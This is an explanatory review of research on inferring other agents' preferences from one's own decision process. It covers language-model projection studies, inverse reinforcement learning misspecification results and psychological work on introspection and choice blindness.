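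Unlike Self Other-Modeling, this method relies on the agent's explicit model of itself, so the quality of that model matters. An agent that only cleans a river may stop encountering apples, and its model may then stop estimating their value accurately, so Mohamed and colleagues kept replaying the agent's rare rewards to it. In a game where a hit from another agent's beam took away 50 points and an apple earned one, the model learned mostly about the beam. In that game, the self-referencing agents fell furthest behind those that saw true rewards.

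Mohamed and colleagues also made two of the five agents value apples twice as much as the others did, so each group misjudged what apples were worth to the other. The agents still cooperated, and the poorest agent still did better than when agents saw the true rewards. But this was a lenient test, because even the agents that saw the true rewards did not leave more apples for those who valued them more.

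Other researchers study agents that do not use themselves as a model for others. *TransAM* (2025) describes a network that learns a compact representation of other agents from the controlled agent's own observations. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that networks with memory can learn to model their partners without a built-in module for it.

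### When there is no goal input

Most networks have no input marked "goal". A program could still adjust part of a network's internal activity until the network reproduced an observed act, but the resulting pattern might represent a want, a belief, a habit or a mixture of them, with nothing to show which part was the goal.

In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the closest equivalent is to state a goal in the prompt and see what the model does. But a sentence in a prompt may change more than a goal. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models, sometimes adding one sentence about the model's character. One experiment measured framing, the human tendency to prefer a sure thing when the options are gains and a gamble when they are losses. When the prompt named the experiment, an open-weight OpenAI model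 chose the sure option 62 percentage points more often for gains than for losses. When the prompt also described the model as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, the difference reversed to −32 points. The added sentence changed how the model handled risk, even though it stated no goal.

### Do language models project their choices onto people?

A language model learned most of its behavior from text that people wrote, so its "own case" partly reflects other people's. If it expects people to choose as it would, it may be projecting its own choice onto them, or it may have learned both the choice and the expectation from the same text.

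Psychologists test for projection by asking people to make a choice and then estimate how many others would make the same one. People tend to give higher estimates for the option they chose, which is known as the false consensus effect. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four language models the stories that Lee Ross and colleagues used with students in 1977, each with two options. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for the first option was when the respondent chose it than when the respondent chose the other.

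| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | People (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket: sign or refuse | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket: pay or contest | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme: vote for or against | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Twelve of the sixteen gaps for the models are statistically significant, though most are smaller than the human gaps. But Choi and colleagues told the models which option they had supposedly chosen, because the models' free choices were too one-sided to compare. GPT-4, for example, played 40 different students and chose to write the term paper alone all 40 times. They report that the effect also appeared among free choices where both options occurred.

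A second experiment suggests that the estimates depended more on the prompt than on any standing preference. Choi and colleagues added arguments against the option the model had supposedly chosen. In the supermarket story, the gap reversed in all four models, and Mixtral's went from 40.5 points to −33.0.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models, including a version of GPT-5, whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly over aphorisms. The models could be projecting their own views onto other people, but a model that has learned majority opinion would give the same pattern without using its own view.

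Two studies from 2026 count against simple projection. Bose ran a false consensus test in which the population was repeated samples from the same model. The samples nearly all agreed, but the model estimated only modest majorities, 3.8 to 18.5 points too low. Bose treats this gap as a flaw in the test rather than evidence that models underestimate agreement among people, because repeated samples from one model are not a human population. Still, a model that simply projected its own choice would have guessed higher.

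In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents that privately opposed a policy were in a discussion where most others went along with it. Although 80% of the group privately opposed the policy, the dissenters' average estimate of that share was 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, so they relied more on what the others said in public than on their own case. The paper gives an even lower average for Kimi-K2.7, which contradicts its report that almost none of that model's estimates fell below 50%.

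The evidence is thinner for newer models. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran twelve studies, including Ross's, with ten models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 for reaching the same conclusions as the human data. That score pools all twelve studies, so it is weak evidence about projection in particular.

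### Do they expect people to be too rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles with known human answers. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's choices correlated with that rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. Without written reasoning, its predictions were noisier and matched neither the rule nor people's choices well.

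They also had the models infer preferences from choices. In an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, taking that sweet and giving up two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes choosers are rational apart from random noise. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

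GPT-4o therefore inferred preferences from choices much as people do, but people overestimate each other's rationality, so the agreement doesn't show that either is right. An observer who overestimates the rationality of the worker who took £50 today will tend to conclude that she preferred it, and overlook the possibility that she gave in to temptation.

Projection alone doesn't seem to explain these predictions. GPT-4o's choices for itself were nearly as rational, with a correlation of 0.90 with the rule, which is consistent with projection. But when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and came closer to what people had chosen. If it were just applying its own decision process to everyone, it should have made the same predictions for monkeys. Liu and colleagues suspect the training text is the cause, since editors remove mistakes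 from books and articles, leaving a flattering record of how people think. Researchers could test for projection directly by training a model to choose differently and checking whether its predictions of other people change as well.

These experiments date from 2024, and later findings on how models choose are less uniform. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answer more like people in tasks about preferences, but often rationally in tasks about beliefs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy documented human behaviour even when the prompt describes it as a bias, and that they wrongly treat what people do, lapses included, as what people prefer.

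A model also does not always have a single way of choosing that it could use as its own case. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The same OpenAI model never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but went along 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. That model's answer about what it would have done in someone else's place would depend on how the question described the situation.

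## How far does an error about oneself distort the intent one infers?

The distortion depends on which part of their own decision-making observers are wrong about, and on whether they reason from a description of that process or run the process itself. An error can leave the inferred preference unchanged or reverse it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have proved general results about these kinds of error.

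### An example with numbers

Suppose a worker often has to choose between A now and B in a month, and takes A 73% of the time. Her choices are noisy in the way that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes:

log-odds of taking A = β × (A − d × B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of her chance of taking A to her chance of taking B. On the right, A and B stand for how much she wants each thing, and d is the fraction of B's value that survives the delay. The higher the noise parameter β, the more closely her choices follow these values. Suppose β is 1 and an onlooker knows that A is worth 2 to her. If her odds of taking A are 73 to 27, the log-odds are about 1, so delayed B counts for about 1 in her choice.

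B's true value to her depends on d. If delay cuts value to a quarter, B is worth 4, so she wants B twice as much as A but usually takes A out of impatience. This conclusion already relies on the normative assumption that her discounting belongs to her planner and not to her reward function.

Suppose the onlooker is exactly as impatient as she is but believes he is patient. If he reasons from that belief, he sets d at 1 and concludes that B is worth 1, half as much as A, when she actually prefers B.

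He would do better to ignore his beliefs about himself and make the choice in imagination. He tries out different values for B and sees how often he would take A:

| Value tried for B | What it counts for after the delay | How often he takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 62% |

Of these values, only 4 reproduces her behaviour, so he gets the right answer while still believing he is patient. But imagining the choice once would give him only an A or a B. To estimate the percentages, he must imagine it many times or have some sense of how torn he is. Even with 100 repetitions at each value, chance would typically shift the percentages by about four points.

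An error about noise can do less harm. Suppose he allows for the impatience but thinks β is 2. A gap of 0.5 between A and delayed B is then enough to explain her choices, so delayed B counts for 1.5 and B is worth 6. He overestimates B but still knows that she prefers it. Underestimating β is riskier, because any estimate below two-thirds puts B below 2 and reverses the order. The order can reverse only because he holds A at 2. If he also had to infer A, from how often she takes A over nothing at all, doubling β would halve both values, to 1 and 2, and no error about β could change their order.

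Using his own decision process as a model misleads the impatient onlooker when the other person decides differently. Suppose a colleague also takes A 73% of the time, but for her delay cuts value only to 0.8. Delayed B again counts for 1, so B is really worth 1.25 and she prefers A. The onlooker infers 4 as before, which gets her preference backwards. If he had falsely believed he was patient, he would have inferred 1, which is closer. To correct his answer, he needs to know that delayed things keep 3.2 times as much of their value for her as for him. He can then divide 4 by 3.2 to get 1.25. He could work out this ratio without knowing either discount, by comparing how the two of them choose when the delayed option is something they value equally.

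Rough knowledge is often enough. For the impatient worker, any d below one-half makes B greater than 2, so an onlooker who thought that delay cut value to 40% (d = 0.4) would still get her preference right.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors about how someone decides are harmless. They write planners as functions. The observer assumes the planner f, while the agent really follows g. If the agent's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward function R_h that would explain it:

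f(R_h) = g(R*)

An error is harmless if every such R_h agrees with R* in the respects that matter. Skalse and Abate use a strict standard, which requires R_h and R* to rank all policies in the same order, and a looser one, which requires only that they have the same best policies. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data.

If the observer assumes noisy rationality, a wrong β is the only error that is harmless by the strict standard. By the looser standard, the assumption is harmless for any agent that takes the best actions most often and has some chance of taking every other action. The worker falls outside even this larger group, because she usually takes A although she wants B more. If the observer assumes perfect rationality, no error is harmless by either standard.

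Noise is a special case because misjudging it amounts to misjudging the scale of the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if scale makes no difference in a continuous model of behaviour, the model predicts the same behaviour for every reward function. This is because any two reward functions could be shrunk towards zero, where they meet, without changing the behaviour, so both would have to produce the same policy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on the equivalence between noise and scale. If the learner assumes a noise parameter of η but the expert's is η_E, the learner infers the expert's rewards multiplied by η_E/η, which accounts for the halving in the worked example.

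A wrong noise parameter can still do harm when data is limited. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify this parameter, and that a wrong value can bias or lose the signal the program learns from.

Getting the form of the noise wrong can also reverse the preference one infers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. It constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which people usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No reward function with the standard noise could produce this cycle. On a weighted average of the comparisons, people favour a and b over c and d, yet the best-fitting reward function gives c and d the higher average reward.

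Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions. It is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the two have little to do with each other. For noisy rationality, they prove that the inferred reward function is certain to lie within a distance ε of the true one if and only if

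g = f ∘ t

for some transformation t that never moves a reward function further than ε. In other words, the agent must behave exactly as the observer's model predicts for someone with slightly different wants. The impatient worker behaves like a patient person to whom B is worth a quarter as much, so t divides B by four. If B were worth 10 to her, this would not change the order, because 2.5 is still more than A's 2. At 4, it does.

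### Can a small error have a large effect?

Skalse and Abate find that even tiny errors about discounting can be serious. They prove that if an agent discounts at a constant rate and the observer's rate differs from it at all, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what the agent's actions lead to.

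Suppose an agent values a reward one step away at 90% of its full value. If it gains 90 points for entering a certain state and loses 100 for leaving it by any route, the expected loss is worth 90 on entry and cancels the gain. The agent behaves as it would without these extra rewards, so nobody watching can tell whether they are there. An observer who assumes the agent values the next step at 89% would count them as a net gain of 1 point. If they were a thousand times larger, the observer would count a net gain of 1,000, which could outweigh everything else the agent wants.

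A third result covers any model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards. Some reward functions that rank policies in nearly opposite orders lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, someone who very slightly likes a thing and someone who dislikes it equally slightly both choose almost at random. An observer may therefore mistake one for the other if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from the observer's model.

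These are worst-case results, so a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to void a guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that knowing more about what the agent might want can make the inference reliable. For instance, the result about discounting no longer applies if only one step in the environment can carry a reward. The worked example is protected in a similar way because only the value of B is unknown. An onlooker who takes d to be 0.26 instead of 0.25 puts B at 3.85 instead of 4.

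Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they start with a bad case of their own. They describe what a person wants by a set of numbers θ*, and the observer's best estimate by θ̃. They measure the error in the observer's model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability. When actions vary continuously, they prove that for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose divergence from the model is as small as one likes, but for whom

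‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared error possible)

Their proof constructs a person who behaves just as the model predicts, except that the person overvalues a tiny range of actions around each one the observer sees. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low numbers but overvalue numbers very close to 1. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, since their quirks would have to match the data exactly.

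They then prove that the average error has a limit if behaviour responds to wants in a regular way:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between person and model)

The condition, strong log-concavity with constant c, means roughly that once an action starts to become less attractive as a want grows stronger, it never becomes more attractive again. The worked example meets this condition as long as B's value has an upper limit. But Hong and colleagues found a simple maze that violates it, where going up is best when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

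For a wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ the observer's. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to about 3.6. That is a loose limit, considering that someone who predicts a coin toss when the person always makes the same choice has a divergence of only 0.69. The formula shows that the divergence must vanish as the discount error does, but does not show that it is small to begin with.

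The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring about the size of the distortion. In simulated mazes, people undervalued the future or underestimated their chance of slipping, and small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people then played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players. As they moved the observer's model closer to this program, the observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. But the observer had to infer only a single number, the pad's location, and the program combined all ten players into one model.

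Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they measure error by the distance between sets of numbers, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The two sets of results are compatible, since the worst cases come mostly from reward functions that are hard or impossible to tell apart by observing behaviour, and Hong and colleagues set these aside. A small error about oneself can therefore distort the inferred intent most when the observer has little idea what the other person might want.

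Similar limits apply to errors about the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers learners who cannot see the whole situation and know only roughly how it changes. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in their beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter.

An observer can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines cases where the inferred reward for each state matches how promising that state is, so that a step towards a goal seems good in itself. In its main example, an agent that pursues the inferred reward averages −1 per step, while the best policy earns more than zero.

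### When a known bias helps

Someone else's irrationality can be useful evidence if the observer models it correctly. A patient worker who never made mistakes would take B every time, whether it was worth 3 or 300, so the observer would learn only that B was worth more than 2, whereas the noisy, impatient worker's choices reveal that it is worth 4.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that the advantage can be as large as possible. They measure how much a person's behaviour reveals about their reward by mutual information, I, which is zero when it reveals nothing. If the person could have any of N equally likely reward functions, there are situations in which

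I(reward; rational behaviour) = 0 and I(reward; irrational behaviour) = log N

so rational behaviour reveals nothing and irrational behaviour reveals everything. This is true even when the irrationality is ordinary noisy choice between two options.

In simulations, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested could be more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. One test used a simulated driver with four possible reward functions. The driver's behavior revealed about half of the information needed to tell the four apart when it planned only three steps ahead, but almost nothing when it planned seven steps ahead, because it then merged in much the same way under all four.

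The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes bias for noise. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume that a biased person was noisily rational, the observer's conclusions could be worse than their starting beliefs. The observer often did much better when they identified the right kind of bias, even if they got its strength wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming noisy rationality.

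This favours using one's own decision process to simulate other people over reasoning from a flattering self-description. An observer who shares the other person's kind of bias automatically includes it in the simulation, even if its strength differs a little. An observer who reasons from the belief that he is rational apart from occasional slips makes the mistake that did the most harm in these simulations.

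### Learning how someone decides

An observer whose own case is a poor guide could try to learn the other person's planner from behaviour. Because behaviour alone cannot separate planner from reward function, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, added assumptions. They supposed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions:

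1. The observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. A neural network learns the person's planner from those, and the observer uses it to infer what the person wanted in the rest.
2. The observer knows none of the rewards, but the person is close to rational. The network first learns to plan perfectly, and then adjusts its planning and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

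They tested both methods on twelve simulated people in mazes, six of whom also made random errors. The score was the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals. The first method averaged 89.5% and the second 86.4%. Networks that assumed noisy rationality averaged 79.7%, and those that assumed perfect rationality 67.0%. Without training on perfect planning, the second method's average fell to 2.6%, so it depended heavily on the assumption that people are nearly rational.

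Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximate planning of neural networks reduces performance more than learning the biases improves it. An exact planner that assumed rationality scored 98.1% when the person was rational, against 86.9% for the first method. But their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner did better for all six people who made no random errors, but the first method did better for five of the six who did make them, and the exact planner averaged only 71.9% overall.

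Later work has moved away from the idea that everyone has one fixed planner that the observer must recover. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which the rewards are known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human error assumed that people's policies never change, and instead studies people who are still learning.

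*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the standard model but varies the noise parameter, so that choices that probably reflect a bias count for less. This would make the patient onlooker less sure that the worker prefers A, but it would not lead him to infer that she prefers B.

An observer could use his own past choices as the examples with known rewards. He could compare what he wanted on each occasion with what he did, and so learn how his wants lead to his actions without observing the process directly. But he would have to know what he had wanted each time.

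## How well do people know why they chose as they did?

People readily explain their past choices, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they have little or no direct access to what caused them. Their explanations are, on this account, mostly guesses based on what would plausibly cause such a choice. Later experiments have narrowed this conclusion by showing that people can often report how much weight they gave each factor better than experts expected.

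Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that others do not. A person knows what he is paying attention to and whether he is pursuing a particular intention, and he knows his feelings and plans better than an observer does. They called this content. They thought people cannot observe the operations that lead from what they perceive and want to what they do, which they called process. In terms of reward functions and planners, they thought people know roughly what they want, but not how their planners work.

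People can also misremember the content of their own attitudes. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973, in which high school students gave their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, small groups of students who agreed with each other discussed the issue with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. They then tried to recall their original opinions, knowing that the researchers could check, and on average they remembered having opposed busing all along. An observer who tries to remember what he wanted last year may likewise recall what he wants now.

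### An influence that shoppers denied

Nisbett and Wilson, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected them, virtually all said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

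Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think Nisbett and Wilson's interviewer asked shoppers about the wrong thing. Shoppers tend to look at goods from left to right. Suppose they compare each pair of stockings with the one before and prefer the new pair if it seems no worse. If the stockings are identical, they will always choose the last pair. Position affects only the order in which they look, so a shopper who follows this rule can truthfully say she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To show that the shoppers didn't know how they decided, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs one after another. Smith and Miller first made this argument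 in 1978.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it afterwards. A shopper might be well aware of comparing pairs of stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison.

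These replies defend the shopper's honesty, and perhaps her introspection, but they do not make her account a reliable guide to other people. Suppose she watches another woman take the pair on the far right. If she reasons from her own explanation, she will correctly conclude that the woman wanted good stockings. But if she believes she chose her own pair for its weave, she will also conclude that the woman prefers that weave, even though both would have taken whichever pair came last. Her mistake about the planner leads her to credit the other woman with a taste that woman may not have.

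Nisbett and Wilson found that people were similarly unaware of how word associations influenced their answers. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as the brand name Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

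Some of these students were probably right. Since 10% gave the expected answers without prompting, about half of those who gave them after memorising the word pairs would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that a prompt may have been only one of several causes, so a student whose mother used Tide could have named a more important one. But when the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, the students' answers bore little relation to the real effects. Nobody reported an influence for some words, while for others many more people reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

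### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson claim that people explain their own responses using causal beliefs that they mostly share with others of their culture. In their example, a woman who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may not have examined her enjoyment at all. She may instead have used theory-based inference on herself, by asking why people enjoy parties, thinking of the obvious answer and quickly checking that her worst enemies had not been there.

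This allows people to be right about themselves without introspection. Someone who dislikes a stranger because the stranger hit him will give the correct reason, since the blow was hard to miss and is a plausible reason for dislike. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be wrong when the real cause is easy to overlook or seems too trivial to matter, or when a more plausible cause is available. Besides the position of goods on a table, they cite the number of bystanders, which affects whether people help someone in distress even though people deny that it influences them.

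People can mistake a plausible cause of their thinking for the real one, as an experiment by Norman Maier in 1931 shows. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution, a difficult one, was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Just under a third of them eventually said that the moving cord had helped. Before moving the cord, Maier gave some people a hint that he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt whether even the people who correctly named the moving cord had observed its effect on their thinking.

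People can even reverse cause and effect when explaining their own judgments. In a study of the halo effect, the tendency of one impression of a person to affect the others, Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and intolerant in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version said instead that these traits had made them like him less.

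People also reported influences that made no measurable difference. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib did not change how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another study, viewers watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had.

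These failures do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own failed predictions support their account. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter had one. They were no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them, as one would expect if everyone was consulting similar beliefs.

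Experience rarely corrects such beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. He can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during his most stressful week, he can suppose that the stress exhausted him.

### Do people know more than an observer?

If explanations come from shared beliefs, an outsider should be able to explain a person's choice as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and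 reported how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who had seen no file guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would change how much they liked the person.

The table gives the correlation of the average reports with the observers' guesses and with the true effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Judgement | Match with observers' guesses | Match with true effects |
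|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, a judgement for which their culture provides clear rules, and observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other judgements, participants and observers agreed with each other but not with the facts. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows just the general situation.

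That is a sensible standard, but the experiment was a weak way to apply it. Each correlation compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact, so a figure of 0.14 could easily arise even if people had considerable insight. The figures are also averages over people. If the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to half the participants and put off the rest, each participant could correctly report its effect on her, and the average effect would still be close to zero. Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each participant's judgements with her own reports. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that they found small but statistically significant correlations. Participants who said that a fact had raised their opinion tended to give above-average ratings.

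Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson's theory is hard to refute. If accurate reports count as correct guesses and inaccurate ones as failures of introspection, no report could count against it. Comparing participants with observers partly answers this objection, since more accurate reports from participants would be evidence against the theory. But *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the comparison is confounded, because participants and observers may give similar answers for different reasons.

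Another objection is that each participant saw only one version of the file, so even the researchers could not tell what effect the coffee had until they compared people who had read about it with people who had not. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that "life itself has a between design", meaning that nobody meets the same applicant both with and without the coffee. They also worried that people who saw many versions could work out their own habits from their responses. MacCoun thinks their standard is so strict that hardly any experiment would meet it.

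Experiments in which each person made many judgements have had mixed results. In a 1980 experiment by White, people rated fictitious strangers and reported what had influenced their ratings. On three of five traits, those who reported immediately were more accurate than those who waited a week, but the difference disappeared when White averaged across people as Nisbett and Bellows had done. In 1981, Wright and Rip had 140 high school students and their parents rank hypothetical colleges. Family members described their own preferences more accurately than each other's, even though they had lived together for years.

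Research on mood, by contrast, suggests that people are poor judges of what affects it. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with factors such as the weather and the day of the week. Afterwards, the women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from what the records showed, and outsiders gave almost the same answers as the women. A similar study in 1982 found the same. A mood may have many causes, spread over weeks, whereas someone ranking colleges has all the relevant facts in front of them.

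### Explaining a choice one did not make

In these experiments, researchers have to establish the real cause of a choice before they can say that someone has explained it wrongly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this difficulty by having people explain choices they had not made. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many participants did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the woman they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue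 Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no research programme had carried on.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar figure of 16.9% from a computerised version in Singapore. People noticed more swaps once they had caught one, and when they were more certain of their choice. The swaps also shifted participants' preferences towards the faces they believed they had chosen. This shift was present some minutes later but did not last for days or weeks. During those minutes, a participant who treated his choices as evidence of what he wanted would have been relying on a choice he had not made.

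How often people notice that their choice has been swapped depends greatly on how researchers count. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 18.9% of swaps at once, but the total rose to 60.9% when researchers included people who later said they had noticed. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% at once, while more than half said afterwards that they had noticed something. Younger children choosing toys noticed about half of the swaps immediately. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where researchers altered people's ratings instead of swapping their choices, people detected 40.5% of the changes.

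Participants in choice blindness experiments who say later that they noticed the swap may have kept quiet out of politeness, or they may be reinterpreting what happened after learning of the trick. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues, partly from pupil measurements, that many participants do detect the swap, and suggests that those who don't may have had only a vague idea of their choice to begin with. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had convinced him that participants were not simply afraid to mention that something was odd.

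The people who were fooled explained the swapped photographs with as much feeling, detail and confidence as the photographs they had really chosen. A fluent, heartfelt explanation is therefore not evidence that the speaker knows the cause of the choice. But this doesn't show that people also invent their reasons for real choices. Someone who likes dark hair and has forgotten which of two similar faces she picked may mistakenly say that she picked the dark-haired one for its hair, even though she is right that she likes dark hair.

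Some of the most striking confabulations come from patients whose surgeons had treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a patient whose left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He pointed to a chicken with the hand his left hemisphere controlled and to a shovel with the other. When the experimenter asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that gave this answer had not seen the snow scene, which the shovel matched. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who stood up when researchers showed his right hemisphere the command to do so, then explained that he had needed to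 stretch.

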